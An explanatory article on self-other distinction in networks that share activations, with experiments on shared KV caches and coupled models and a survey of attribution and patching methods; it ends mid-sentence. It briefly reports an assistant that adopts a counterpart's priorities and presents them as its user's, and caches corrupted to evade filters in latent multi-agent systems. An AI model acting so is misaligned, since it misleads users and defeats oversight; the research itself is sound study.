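# How neural networks that share internal computation might come to distinguish self from other, and how to detect it

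## What would it mean for a network to tell its own activations from external ones?

Self-other distinction in a neural network is the capacity to treat the network's own signals differently from external ones. The term comes from psychology, where it means keeping one's own representations apart from another person's. Animal nervous systems solve a simple version of this problem. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a singing cricket, which suppresses its response to its own chirps.

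This question arises mainly when engineers connect networks so that they share internal computation. Language models that work together usually write text to each other, which is slow and can drop part of what the sender computed. Newer methods pass one model's internal state directly to another, so the receiving model computes with numbers that another model produced. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen works of this kind, up to July 2026. *Mine or Yours?* (Xu, 2026) describes how this could go wrong when an assistant negotiating for one user reads its counterpart's internal state. The assistant could adopt the counterpart's priorities and report them as its own user's.

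### Two models that write to one layer

A neural network is a chain of layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. Training sets the network's weights, and the numbers it computes from a particular input are its activations. Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token, called the residual stream, through all the layers. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so a vector x becomes x + F(x), where F is the layer's computation. The formula follows *[Review] A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2026), a set of notes on Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), the basis for this way of describing transformers.

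Attention moves information between tokens. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and the better a key matches, the more of that earlier token's value flows into the current one. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so software stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step, as *DéjàVu* (2024) explains. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) describes the cache and the residual stream as the two natural carriers for sharing internal state.

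Suppose A and B are two copies of one language model. A has a private instruction to pick the fastest delivery service, and B has one to pick the most reliable. At some layer, A contributes a vector a, B contributes a vector b, and the later layers of both models take the sum s = a + b as input. A and B are components of the joint system, and the layer that holds s is a shared layer. Real vectors have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the difficulty. If a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 3), then s = (3, 4).

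An experimenter can record each contribution by saving a and b before they are added. The later layers receive the sum s = (3, 4), which would be the same if the contributions had been (1, 2) and (2, 2). The network may therefore have no trace of where each part of s came from, even though the experimenter has a complete record.

The origin can survive the addition if, for example, A only ever writes to the first entry and B only to the second. Then (3, 4) splits into A's 3 and B's 4. In a real network, the two would use different subspaces (sets of directions in the vector). *Talking Heads* reports that layers of a language model write features into small subspaces for later layers to read, though those layers belong to one model and trained together. A might instead add a constant marker to everything it writes, or keep a copy of its own vector a from before the merge and subtract it from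 s, which leaves b. Any feature of the activations that carries this kind of information is a source signal. The question is whether training produces one and whether the network then reads it.

Sharing through a KV cache is a little different, because A's and B's entries stay separate until an attention head reads them. Software can easily track whose entry is whose. *LOCAL* (2026) describes a cache manager that records the agent's identity, but in a table outside the model. A key encodes the position at which the model read a token and, as Xu points out, has no field for the owner. Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem in *ParaThinker*, where one model writes several lines of reasoning in parallel and then merges them. Tokens from different lines had the same positions, so the model could not tell which line a token came from. To distinguish the lines, they added a learned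 vector, different for each line, to every key and value.

### Sharing weights, context or activations

People say loosely that models "share" computation, and only some kinds of sharing raise the question of whether a network can tell its own activations from external ones. For example, a company may serve thousands of users with copies of one model. The copies have the same weights, but nothing computed for one conversation enters another, so no copy receives external activations that it could distinguish from its own.

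Models can also share a context, as when someone pastes A's answer into B's prompt. This raises a weaker form of the question, because only the words are external and B computes all the activations for them itself. B can also use names, role headers, the text's place in the conversation and its style to identify the source. The task can be trivial when the model can look back at its own output. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), models identified the words they had generated with 100% accuracy because those words were still in the context when the question came.

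The question arises in full when activations that A computed enter B's computation. Xu compared this case with the other two, using two copies of Qwen3-4B and then two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, small open models from Alibaba and Meta. Each copy read a card that described four delivery plans and gave that copy a priority. Only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge for Thursday deliveries. Xu then let every attention head of the receiver read the partner's KV cache along with the receiver's own. Each head now outputs (1 − β)u + βv, where u is what it would take from the receiver's cache, v is what it would take from the partner's, and β is the share of attention that goes to the partner's, so the receiver's subsequent activations mix the two sources.

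The receiver gave the partner's surcharge in every answer, so the content had reached it. Xu also asked the receiver which priority it had been assigned at the start. The table shows how often it named the partner's priority.

| How the partner's content reached the receiver | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No link (same weights only) | 0% | 0% |
| Text message signed by the partner | 0% | 0% |
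| Unsigned text message | 14.6% | 0% |
| Partner's cache, at the same positions as the receiver's | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Partner's cache, moved in front of the receiver's | 5.0% | 43.4% |

We would expect about half from a receiver that ignored ownership, since each priority belonged to the receiver as often as to the partner. The comparison with text is imperfect because the message held only a short reflection by the partner and came after the receiver's card, whereas the cache held the partner's whole card and note. Still, the partner's name was in the cache throughout, and rewriting the card in the third person ("Participant Lambda was assigned...") barely helped.

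### Four claims

"The network tells self from other" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that a signal's source can be read from the network's activations. To test this, a researcher trains a probe, a simple classifier, to predict from the activations whether a signal came from A or from B. But if A always writes about speed and B about reliability, the probe can score perfectly by detecting the topic. Li and colleagues avoided this by placing the same text in a conversation as the model's own message, as a user's message and as a system message, so that only the role differed. In 13 of 25 open models, the internal representations separated the model's own message from the other two.

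The source of an activation may be readable without affecting what the network does. *LatentLens* (2026) makes the general point that a hidden state can encode information without giving the receiving model a useful input. The next claim is therefore that the network uses the source, so its behaviour changes when the source signal is changed and the content is kept the same. Li and colleagues ran this sort of test by taking the model's own message and replacing its values along a few directions per layer with those from the same text presented as a user's message. In all seven configurations they edited, the model then claimed to have written the message at most 7% of the time. Six other models carried the source signal but did not use it to recognise their own messages, which they failed to do at all.

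An overall change in performance also does not establish that a network uses the activations it receives. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, passed internal states between copies of Qwen3-4B on 100 school mathematics problems and found that accuracy changed by only −1 percentage point. This was the net result of two effects. A message made for a different problem lowered the receiver's accuracy by 6.17 points, and replacing it with content from the right problem raised accuracy by 5.17. They also compared the sender's message with one that the receiver generated for itself using the same amount of compute. A test of self-other distinction needs a control like this because a receiver might react to any extra input, whoever produced it.

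To distinguish self from other, each component must also classify a signal as "mine" or "not mine" relative to itself. Suppose models A and B share a layer, and training gives that layer a reliable marker for signals from A. A should treat the marker as "own", and B should treat the same marker as "external". If both models simply rely on any signal with that marker, they have learned that A is a good source, which is useful but isn't a distinction between self and other. The correct classification depends on whether the source and the receiver are the same model, so a fixed label isn't enough on its own.

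If A and B are exact copies and their later layers receive only s, they compute the same result, so one cannot classify s as "own" while the other classifies it as "external". They need some difference between them, which could be different weights after the shared layer, a private cache, or a saved copy of what the component itself wrote. The findings of Li and colleagues suggest a related problem, though they studied single models and did not test it. If a model marks its own messages internally, a cache from its copy may arrive with the copy's messages already marked as "own".

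The natural test is to swap the two copies' priorities. Xu did this and added together the rates at which the receiver named its partner's priority before and after the swap. If the receiver names speed 70% of the time and reliability 30%, regardless of which copy holds which, the two rates are 70% and 30%, and their sum is 1. A receiver that favoured its own record would bring the sum below 1. With the caches at the same positions, Xu found sums of 0.99 in Qwen and 0.98 in Llama, so which copy held a priority had practically no effect on the receiver's answers.

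Moving the cache to the front reduced the influence of the partner's priority on the answers, which made Qwen appear to improve. But a receiver that had sorted the two priorities by owner would also get better at identifying the partner's, and both models got worse. Qwen identified it in 12.8% of answers after the move, down from 17.3%, and Llama in 31.5%, down from 41.0%.

The last claim is that the system can report the source. Xu asked the receiver whether another participant's memory had been inserted into its own. Qwen said yes in 96.1% of answers when the partner's cache counted double, and in 1.1% when there was no link. But it also said yes in 93.9% when the inserted cache was a copy of its own, so its answers indicated that a cache had been inserted but gave little indication of whose it was.

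Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, found a similar gap between naming content and naming its source. They added a vector for a concept to the activations of Gemma-3-27B, a Google model that reads images, and asked what it saw and what thought, if any, they had injected. With a blank grey image, the model named the concept as a thought, and not as something visible, in 34.7% of trials. When the image showed an unrelated object, it did so in 2.7%. An experimenter supplied the external signal, so the result bears more on reporting in general than on two models sharing a layer. A model can also report a source correctly without using any trace of its earlier computation. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) examines whether a model that explains where its answer came from uses such a trace or just rereads the document. Only the trace would help in a shared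 layer, where there may be no document to read.

### What counts as emergent

A self-other distinction is emergent if the network learns it from the task, without source labels, separate inputs or a gate that already divides its own activations from external ones. The distinction in ParaThinker is not emergent, because Wen and colleagues supplied a learned vector for each line of reasoning. Role headers in a chat are labels too. All 25 models that Li and colleagues tested received these headers, but 12 of them lacked the special treatment of the model's own role that the others had gained in training.

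*The Bicameral Model* (Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu, 2026) presents a harder case, a real counterpart of A and B. It couples two frozen language models through their residual streams. At the coupling layer the receiver's state h becomes (1 − g)h + gT(p), where p is the partner's state, T translates it into the receiver's terms, and g is a gate between 0 and 1 that the system computes from h. At g = 0 the receiver's state is unchanged, and at g = 1 the partner's translated signal replaces it. Through training on the task alone, the gate learned when to open, for example when the output of a calculator became available. Although this timing emerged from training, the separation of own from external activations was built in, because h and p had separate places in the formula before any learning started.

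For the distinction to emerge through training, the later layers would have to receive the merged vector and be trained on a task that rewards working out which activations are the network's own. *Marti-5* (2025), a proposal for an explicit self-model, describes the possible result as a by-product spread over many activations and very hard to identify.

None of the four claims implies consciousness. A speakerphone subtracts its own loudspeaker's sound from its microphone input, and nobody thinks it is conscious. Li and colleagues set subjective experience aside because there is no accepted outside test for it, and Xu makes no claim about it. *Mirror-Neuron Patterns in AI Alignment* (2025) describes a network that has to track its own state and another agent's distress, and it also treats the resulting distinctions as abstractions tied to the task.

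### Is there a direct test?

As of November 2026, Xu's experiment is the closest published test of self-other distinction in activations that two models share. It measured only behaviour and reports. Xu did not probe the internal representations, so the receiver could have contained a signal of the source that did not show up in either measure. Xu also did not train either model. No published experiment appears to have trained components through a shared layer on a task that rewards telling sources apart, and then checked whether each component represents the source relative to itself.

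Xu's receivers had no training with foreign caches before the test, and nothing in the task rewarded them for keeping a foreign cache separate from their own. Their failure is therefore good evidence that ordinary training does not teach these two small models the distinction, but weak evidence about a network whose training rewards it.

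## Which systems let separate models or streams share internal computation?

Engineers connect models or streams of text through their activations to get better or faster answers, not to study self-other distinction. Their systems matter here because each one either gives the receiving network a cue to a signal's origin or leaves the network to infer it. For the Bicameral Model and Bridge, researchers also trained the connection between the streams, which Xu did not do.

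### Two models in lockstep

The Bicameral Model pairs a primary model, which reads the user's question and writes the answer, with an auxiliary model that operates a tool. For arithmetic, Flamant and colleagues used two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model from Alibaba, and gave only the auxiliary a calculator. The auxiliary had instructions for the calculator but never received the text of the question, so all its information about the problem had to come from the primary's activations.

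Each model produces one token per step. In the usual arrangement, a step runs like this:

1. Both models process their latest token up to a chosen middle layer.
2. The interface between them reads the primary's residual stream and merges it into the auxiliary's.
3. Both models continue through some more layers.
4. The interface reads the auxiliary's residual stream, which now reflects the primary's signal, and merges it into the primary's.
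5. Both models run their remaining layers and produce a token each.

If the question is "What is 4 × 3?", the auxiliary writes calc(4*3), and the software inserts "=12" into the auxiliary's text. The primary never receives those tokens, so the result can reach it only through step 4.

Both merges follow the formula from the first section, (1 − g)h + gT(p), where h is the receiver's state, p is the sender's state, T is the translation network and g is the gate. If h = (2, 1), T(p) = (1, 3) and g = 0.25, the merged state is 0.75 × (2, 1) + 0.25 × (1, 3) = (1.75, 1.5). The next layer receives only this mixture.

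Training adjusts the translation networks and the gates, about 1% of all parameters, and leaves both language models unchanged. The loss (the error that training reduces) is the sum of two parts, one for the primary's answer and one for the auxiliary's tool calls. Neither part labels the source of a signal. But the primary has to write prose while the auxiliary writes calculator commands, so the loss penalises either model for producing the other's kind of text. Each must still take in content from the other. This creates a training pressure to keep the two streams apart, though each model's own earlier tokens may be enough to keep it on its own text.

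The table shows the percentage of correct answers. GSM8K is a standard set of school math word problems, and GSM8K-IRL is a harder version by Flamant and colleagues that uses workplace settings and decimal amounts.

| Version | Arithmetic | GSM8K | GSM8K-IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary alone | 36.2 | 49.6 | 12.8 |
| Translation networks, auxiliary bypassed | 48.0 | 40.9 | 9.2 |
| Translation networks, both models | 96.5 | 39.1 | 17.1 |
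| Direct coupling, no adapters | 39.0 | 42.8 | 11.1 |
| Direct coupling with adapters, one gate value | 68.1 | 36.8 | 17.5 |
| Direct coupling with adapters, one gate value per vector entry | 84.2 | 40.8 | 22.2 |

The 96.5% comes from the best of 890 choices of layers to connect, but 95.4% of those choices beat the primary alone. In the bypassed version, the primary's own state passes through both translation networks and returns to the primary. Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of own versus external activations, because the bypassed version also has no calculator. The gap between 48.0% and 96.5% therefore shows that the auxiliary's tool use was valuable, but not whether the primary treated the auxiliary's signal as external.

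On GSM8K, coupling reduced accuracy from 49.6% to about 40%, and none of the 890 versions matched the primary alone. Flamant and colleagues suggest that the perturbations add more noise than signal when the calculator is of little use. Confusion between the two models probably doesn't explain the drop, because accuracy fell to 40.9% even with the auxiliary bypassed.

The channel can carry a lot of detail. In one example with two copies of Qwen3-4B and a Python tool, the auxiliary wrote a correct program for a number sequence it had never read about. It used the primary's activations to recover four starting values, the rule for the next term and three positions in the sequence. So external activations can have specific effects on a receiver, and any self-other distinction requires this.

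### What the gate responds to

Flamant and colleagues traced the gates token by token through a word problem about prices. Near the end, the gate from the primary to the auxiliary opened on words such as "sum", "total" and "all items". It stayed low on the dollar amounts, which the auxiliary had already received. The gate from the auxiliary to the primary stayed near zero until the calculator returned 2300.87, then opened sharply. It also opened when the primary referred back to an earlier result. With the Python tool, this gate opened while the auxiliary was still writing code, and the primary produced blank tokens until the result was ready.

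Nobody specified when the gates should open, but the training examples determined much of the timing. Software placed each tool call after the primary had produced the relevant numbers and before it needed the result, adding blank tokens to the primary's text where there was too little room. Flamant and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, could find the timing without a preset schedule.

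The gate's value g depends only on the receiver's state h, so the gate cannot detect where an incoming signal came from. If an experimenter replaced T(p) with noise, or with a copy of the receiver's own state, g would be the same at that token. The value is closer to an estimate of how useful an outside signal would be, and the formula fixes which signal counts as outside. The gate isn't essential to the cooperation, since versions without a gate also learned useful coupling in preliminary experiments, as did versions that computed the gate from the sender's state.

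The gate into the primary opens when a result arrives, although it reads only the primary's state, so something in that state must indicate that a result is due. That cue could come from the primary's text, for example when it has just written "equals", or from an earlier, weaker signal from the auxiliary. In the second case, the primary would be carrying and using a trace of external input. Flamant and colleagues did not distinguish between these explanations.

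Such traces can persist in the receiver's KV cache. After a merge, the mixed state passes through the remaining layers, and each layer stores keys and values computed from it. Closing the gate (g = 0) blocks new external signals, but later tokens still attend to the stored entries. The cache also doesn't record how open the gate was when it stored each entry. A receiver that had to tell its own activations from external ones would need to do so for its cache as well as for the current input.

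The primary's behaviour also depends on whether an expected signal arrives. When the auxiliary failed to call the calculator, the primary sometimes kept producing spaces indefinitely. Flamant and colleagues fixed this by leaving out about one tool call in 250 during training. To test whether the signal's origin matters too, an experimenter would have to deliver the same result from a different source and see whether the primary treated it differently.

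In one logic puzzle, the primary model wrote that its "neural interface" to a solver had given it the solution. The training examples contained the same sort of phrase at the same point, so the model could have produced this apparent report of an external source without any information about where the solution came from. The paper reports no probe for the source of an activation, and neither model had to identify where a signal originated.

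### Copies coupled without a translator

Two copies of one model already represent information in the same way at the same layer, so Flamant and colleagues also tried coupling them directly. In this version, which they call identity coupling, T(p) is p and training adjusts only the gates. On a multiplication task, the auxiliary called the calculator with the right numbers in 63% of problems at the first measurement, compared with 0% for the version that had to learn a translation. Because the copies represent information in the same way, the format of an incoming state doesn't show that it came from the other copy.

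This version gives the closest hint that a network might need to separate two streams. With gates alone, arithmetic accuracy was 39.0%, hardly better than the 36.2% the primary model scored alone. Flamant and colleagues then inserted adapters, small trainable modules that add a correction to a layer's output. Accuracy rose to 68.1% on average, and to 84.2% when the gate had a separate value for every entry of the vector. In their view, the adapters appear necessary for the models to handle "superposed hidden states", meaning two states added together in one vector.

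Only the first two figures are directly comparable, because the 84.2% result also uses a different gate. The 68.1% is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 11.8 points, while the 39.0% comes from a single run. The 29-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance.

The adapters' role is less clear. They might learn to pick out the partner's part of the mixture. They might also do some of the translating that the missing network would have done, or use their extra parameters to learn the task. The version with adapters has 803,000 trainable parameters, and the version without them has 115,000.

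Results from different adapter placements give some evidence against the last explanation. Flamant and colleagues tested eight arrangements at two coupling depths. Adapters at the coupling layers averaged 46.7% over the three sets of problems in the table, compared with 34.5% for no adapters and 22.0% for adapters at layers 3, 5 and 7. Those early layers come before the merge, so adapters there work only on each model's own state. Extra parameters there lowered the score, which suggests that the useful adapters process the merged state or prepare a state for merging.

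That could still be translation. Even a module that does pick out the partner's contribution might recognize it by its content, because the auxiliary's states concern calculator commands while the primary's concern prose. Removing the adapters and measuring accuracy cannot distinguish these possibilities. Doing so would require a test that varies source and content independently in a coupled pair, like the test proposed later.

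### Mixing parallel answers to one question

A language model often produces several answers to the same question so that software can choose among them. Normally each answer is a separate stream. *Generalized Parallel Scaling with Interdependent Generations* (Dong, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2026) introduced Bridge, a small attention block that lets the streams exchange activations while the model is writing.

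Ordinary attention moves information between the tokens of one answer. Bridge moves it between answers at the same token position, after every feedforward block (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately). If x₁, x₂ and so on are the states of the parallel answers at that position, the block changes the state of answer i to

xᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ

Here vⱼ is a vector computed from xⱼ, and aᵢⱼ is the share of attention that answer i gives to answer j. The sum runs over all unfinished answers to the question, including answer i itself. The largest improvement was on a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.55% to 39.40%. Reinforcement learning without Bridge, the next best method, reached 37.75%, so Bridge's gain over the original model was 39% larger. A control with the same number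 of extra parameters but no exchange between answers did worse than both, so the exchange seems to matter.

The design preserves a stream's identity by keeping its own state xᵢ in the sum at full weight and giving it its own text and KV cache. The signals that arrive through the block don't show which answer they came from. Dong and colleagues left out positional encoding so that the number and order of the answers would not matter, and the answers have no labels. The block's output is one vector that already mixes an answer's own contribution with those of the others.

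Bridge could still learn to distinguish an answer's own state from another's without a label, because attention compares states. Each answer compares a query computed from its own state with several keys, one of which is computed from that same state. Suppose training made each key the exact negative of the query from the same state. If two answers had the states (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their queries equalled those states, each answer's score would be −1 for itself and 0 for the other. Attention would turn these scores into weights of 27% for itself and 73% for the other, and larger queries and keys would push the second weight towards 100%. Each answer would therefore have a source signal relative to itself, even though both use the same rule and parameters.

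This mechanism is only a possibility. Dong and colleagues measured what the Bridge blocks add to the residual stream and found it was small, despite the blocks' effect on accuracy. One cannot tell from its size whether it came mainly from an answer's own state or from the others. The mechanism would also fail whenever two answers are in the same state. All the streams are identical at the end of the question and diverge only once the model has sampled different tokens for them.

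It is also unclear whether training encourages Bridge to learn this. The reward depends only on whether each answer is correct. A stream can use a helpful step regardless of which stream found it, and can continue its own answer by attending to its own text. The answers became slightly more similar with Bridge, but they did not collapse into one. Bridge is relevant to the question of the shared layer because a relative source signal could arise through training, and nobody has looked for one. It is also an easier case than the multi-input networks discussed later, which must carry several signals in the same vector.

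### Sharing a cache and passing it on

Streams can also share attention caches without any training. In *Hogwild! Inference*, Rodionov, Garipov and colleagues (2025) ran several copies of a reasoning model on one problem at the same time. Each copy, or worker, writes its own text while also attending to the others' text, up to the latest token. The workers can divide up the problem, and two workers together produced tokens nearly twice as fast as one.

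Each worker has a cache block for its unfinished paragraph, and a common block holds the prompt and all finished paragraphs. A worker reads the common block first, then the other workers' blocks, and its own block last. The same entry can therefore have different positions for different readers. Suppose the common block has 100 tokens, worker Alice's current paragraph has 20, and worker Bob's has 30. Bob's paragraph occupies positions 101 to 130 when Alice reads it and 121 to 150 when Bob reads it.

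Software can change where a block appears to a reader without recomputing anything, because these models encode position as a rotation. They rotate each key and query by an angle proportional to its position, and position affects how well the two match only through the difference between their angles. To make a block appear further away, the software rotates the reader's query and leaves the stored keys unchanged.

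Position therefore gives each worker a cue to which text is its own, because the block immediately before its next token is always one it wrote. Training on ordinary text prepares a model for this, since the model always continues the words immediately before the next one. But the cue lasts only for the current paragraph. When a worker finishes a paragraph, the software moves that paragraph to the end of the shared history, where all workers' paragraphs appear in the order they were finished.

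From then on, the main cue is the header at the start of every paragraph, which gives the worker's name and a step number, such as "Alice [2]". The prompt also explains the rules of the shared cache. With these cues, a model has to connect its current header with earlier headers of the same name and use the result, but it does not have to find a source signal in the activations.

The workers did this only in part. Rodionov and colleagues found that reasoning models often focused so closely on their current text that they missed another worker's solution or correction. The software therefore interrupted a random worker at regular intervals with the question "Wait, am I doing redundant work?" The models then often noticed the duplication and changed their approach. To answer, a worker has to compare its own work with the others', so this is some evidence that it can use the distinction when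 prompted. However, the names in the headers are enough to explain this, as they would be in an ordinary group chat.

Smaller models had more trouble. Qwen3-1.7B failed to adapt to the shared cache and lost track of the task, and Qwen3-4B had the same problem to a lesser extent. Qwen3-4B was also one of the two models that confused their own priority with a partner's in Xu's experiment. The failures in the two experiments may have a common cause, but Rodionov and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics, and a small model can lose track of a long shared text for many reasons.

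*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) introduces LatentMAS, a different design that passes a cache along a chain of agents. A planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work on a question in turn, and all four can use the same model with different instructions. Only the solver writes text. The other three each run for up to 80 steps. At each step, a matrix adjusts the agent's final hidden state to resemble an ordinary token, and the agent takes the result as its next input. Across nine benchmarks, LatentMAS was up to 14.6% more accurate than its baselines, which were a single model and agents that exchange text.

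When one agent finishes, the software prepends that agent's entire KV cache to the next agent's cache at each layer. The second agent then attends to the keys [K₁; K₂], where K₁ holds the first agent's keys and K₂ holds its own. The software concatenates the values in the same way. K₁ covers the first agent's instructions as well as its reasoning, so the critic attends to both the planner's instructions and its own.

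Zou and colleagues prove that this transfer loses nothing, meaning that the second agent produces the same output as if it had processed the first agent's output as input itself. They present this as an advantage, but if the second agent would have computed the same keys and values from the same input, nothing in them can reveal that another agent computed them. The only cues available to the second agent are those a single model would have after reading one long text, namely the order of the parts and the wording of each agent's instructions.

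To tell its own states from inherited ones, a LatentMAS agent would have to learn that the last set of instructions in its cache is its own and that the earlier reasoning followed another agent's instructions. The benchmarks do not require this distinction, because all the agents work towards the same answer. A solver that treated the planner's reasoning as its own would perform just as well, as long as that reasoning was sound.

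Attribution matters when the inherited states are unreliable. Brito and Baquero (2026) found in *When Latent Agents Lie* that a model coordinating other agents offers little protection against bad inherited states. Corrupted caches sharply reduced its accuracy, and outside filters missed the caches designed to look normal.

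## How can a researcher trace where an activation came from?

An experimenter who runs both models can record every number they compute and follow a signal from the component that produced it to the layers that use it. A source signal, by contrast, is information in the activation itself about which model produced it. In the earlier example, the experimenter can see from the records that s = (3, 4) is the sum of A's (2, 1) and B's (1, 3), but other pairs could have produced the same vector. Tracing can therefore succeed even when there is no source signal, and a complete trace is not evidence that the network can distinguish its own activations from external ones.

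### Splitting the residual stream

The residual stream is easy to split because layers only add to it. Anthropic pointed out that it is the sum of the token's original vector and the output of every earlier layer, and that each attention head adds its part independently of the others. In a shared layer, this sum contains terms from both components. The next layer starts by taking weighted sums of the entries, and each weighted sum also splits into a part from each component. If a neuron gives the two entries of s the weights 1 and 2, it receives 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, of which A's vector supplies 2 + 2 × 1 = 4 and B's supplies 1 + 2 × 3 = 7.

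A researcher who saves a copy of each contribution can calculate exactly what each component delivered to a particular neuron. However, transformers rescale the stream before each layer uses it, by a factor that depends on the whole vector. Researchers usually hold this factor at its recorded value, which makes the arithmetic exact but hides B's effect on the scale of A's contribution.

Later layers can also erase a contribution. Anthropic found hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by writing the negative of what is already in the stream. A record that B wrote something at layer 10 therefore doesn't prove that any of it remains at layer 20.

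Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, turn such a split into percentages. They score each contribution z to a sum y by its closeness to that sum:

max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

Here ‖ ‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. A's contribution to s scores 7 − 4 = 3 and B's scores 7 − 3 = 4, so A gets 43% and B gets 57%. The method starts at the output and works backwards, keeping the contributions above a threshold, to draw a graph of the main routes. It needs only one run of the model. On a standard test task it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated method based on patching (described below). *The Same But Different* (2024), which used both approaches, notes that the routes tend to include more generic components.

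These percentages don't work when contributions cancel. If the own signal is 2 and the external signal is −1, their sum is 1 and both scores are 0, so the formula gives no shares.

Coupled models add another difficulty, because the size of a contribution can depend on both components. In the Bicameral Model, the external term is gT(p), and the receiver's state sets g. In a shared cache, the weight on a partner's entry depends on the receiver's query as well as the partner's key. Ferrando and Voita treat attention weights as constants, so their graphs show what content flowed through attention but not what determined the weights.

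### Removing a signal

A split shows what a neuron received, but not whether the model's answer depended on it. To test this, a researcher can use ablation, which means overwriting the signal and running the rest of the model. Zero ablation replaces the signal with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over many inputs. If the answer changes, the overwritten signal had a causal effect on it.

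Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer to replace an activation with its average rather than with zero, because zero has no special meaning for an activation. Either replacement can put the network in a state that never occurred in training, and the output may then change only because that state is unusual. This is a particular risk in a shared layer, because if the later layers were trained on sums of two signals, a vector containing only one of them is unusual whatever its content.

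The effects of removing each signal also stop adding up once the signals pass through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a neuron receives an own signal of 2 and an external signal of −1.

| Signals present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | ReLU(0) = 0 |
| Own only | ReLU(2) = 2 |
| External only | ReLU(−1) = 0 |
| Both | ReLU(1) = 1 |

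When both signals are present, the output is 1. Removing the own signal lowers the output by 1, so its effect is +1. Removing the external signal raises the output by 1, so its effect is −1. The two effects sum to 0, although the output is 1.

Shapley averaging, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, avoids this mismatch. It adds the signals in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output. If the own signal is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 2, and the external signal then lowers it to 1. If the external signal is added first, it changes nothing, and the own signal then raises the output from 0 to 1. The own signal's average is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and the external signal's is (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5. These sum to 1, the output when both signals are present.

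Splitting the value before the ReLU gives another answer, 2 and −1. All of these answers are valid, but they measure different things. The removal effects predict what happens if one signal is deleted, the Shapley values divide the output under a fixed rule, and the split describes what the neuron received. After a nonlinearity, there is no single answer to how much of an activation is external, so a researcher has to choose a rule before looking at the data. Using zero to represent an absent signal is part of that rule.

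Shapley averaging takes a lot of compute when there are many signals, because n signals have 2ⁿ combinations. Two signals require four runs, including one with neither signal.

### Replacing a signal

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of a model with one from another run, so the researcher can change one fact and keep the rest the same. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" as an example. The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the model on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting some activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, those activations carry information about the landmark. The researcher repeats this for other layers and positions to find where the information is.

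In a shared layer, the researcher would patch B's contribution b and leave A's contribution a unchanged. Suppose B's instruction is to pick the most reliable delivery service in one run and the cheapest in another, while A's instruction stays the same. If inserting b from the first run into the second changes A's answer, B's priority has reached A through the layer. Replacing the whole sum s wouldn't establish this, because s also contains A's own signal.

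Patching detects only what differs between the two runs. In this example, the runs differ in B's priority, so a positive result traces that content. To test for a source signal, a researcher would need two runs in which different components produce the same content.

The direction of the patch also matters. Putting activations from a good run into a bad one tests whether they are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and the reverse tests whether they are necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the difference with logic gates. If the answer needs signals from both A and B (an AND gate), restoring only one doesn't recover the answer, but corrupting either one breaks it. If one signal is enough (an OR gate), restoring either one recovers the answer, but corrupting only one has no effect.

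OR gates are likely in systems whose components work on the same problem. Two Bridge streams may find the same step independently. Corrupting one would then wrongly suggest that the streams never influence each other. Single models also contain such backups. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, other parts of the network restored about 70% of the effect lost to an ablation.

Results also depend on the researcher's choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and of how to corrupt the prompt can change the conclusions. Ferrando and Voita describe a task where the model must name a year later than one in the prompt. Using a comparison prompt ending in "01" made little difference to which attention heads looked important, but using one ending in "00" changed the result. The auditing checklist in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability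 Auditable* (2026) therefore includes repeating the analysis with other metrics, corruptions, random seeds and prompts.

### Following one path at a time

Changing b can affect everything after it, including A's later layers, B's later layers and whatever the two then send each other. Path patching limits the change to one route from a sender to a receiver. In the method from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), the researcher changes the sender while holding the other attention heads at their original values, saves what the receiver computes, and inserts only that into a final run.

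Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended this to any set of paths. They write the network as a graph and copy its parts until every path has its own copy of the input. A network with two layers f₀ and f₁ computes

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. To test the path that runs through both layers, the researcher changes only the first x. If the output stays the same, that path is unimportant for the inputs tested. Each additional layer of this kind doubles the number of paths, so in large models researchers test paths in groups.

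The method can test whether an explanation that sounds complete really is. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied it to induction, continuing a phrase that appeared earlier in the text, in a small two-layer model. The simplest textbook mechanism explained only 28.2% of the effect of the attention heads involved. Adding paths that carried the same token's information through other heads raised this to 48.6%. An account of how B's signal reaches A could be just as incomplete, even if every path in it is real.

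### Building a graph of features

The methods so far trace whole vectors, attention heads or layers. Attribution graphs trace features, which are learned units that often correspond to something a person can name, such as a colour or a city. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph for one prompt as follows:

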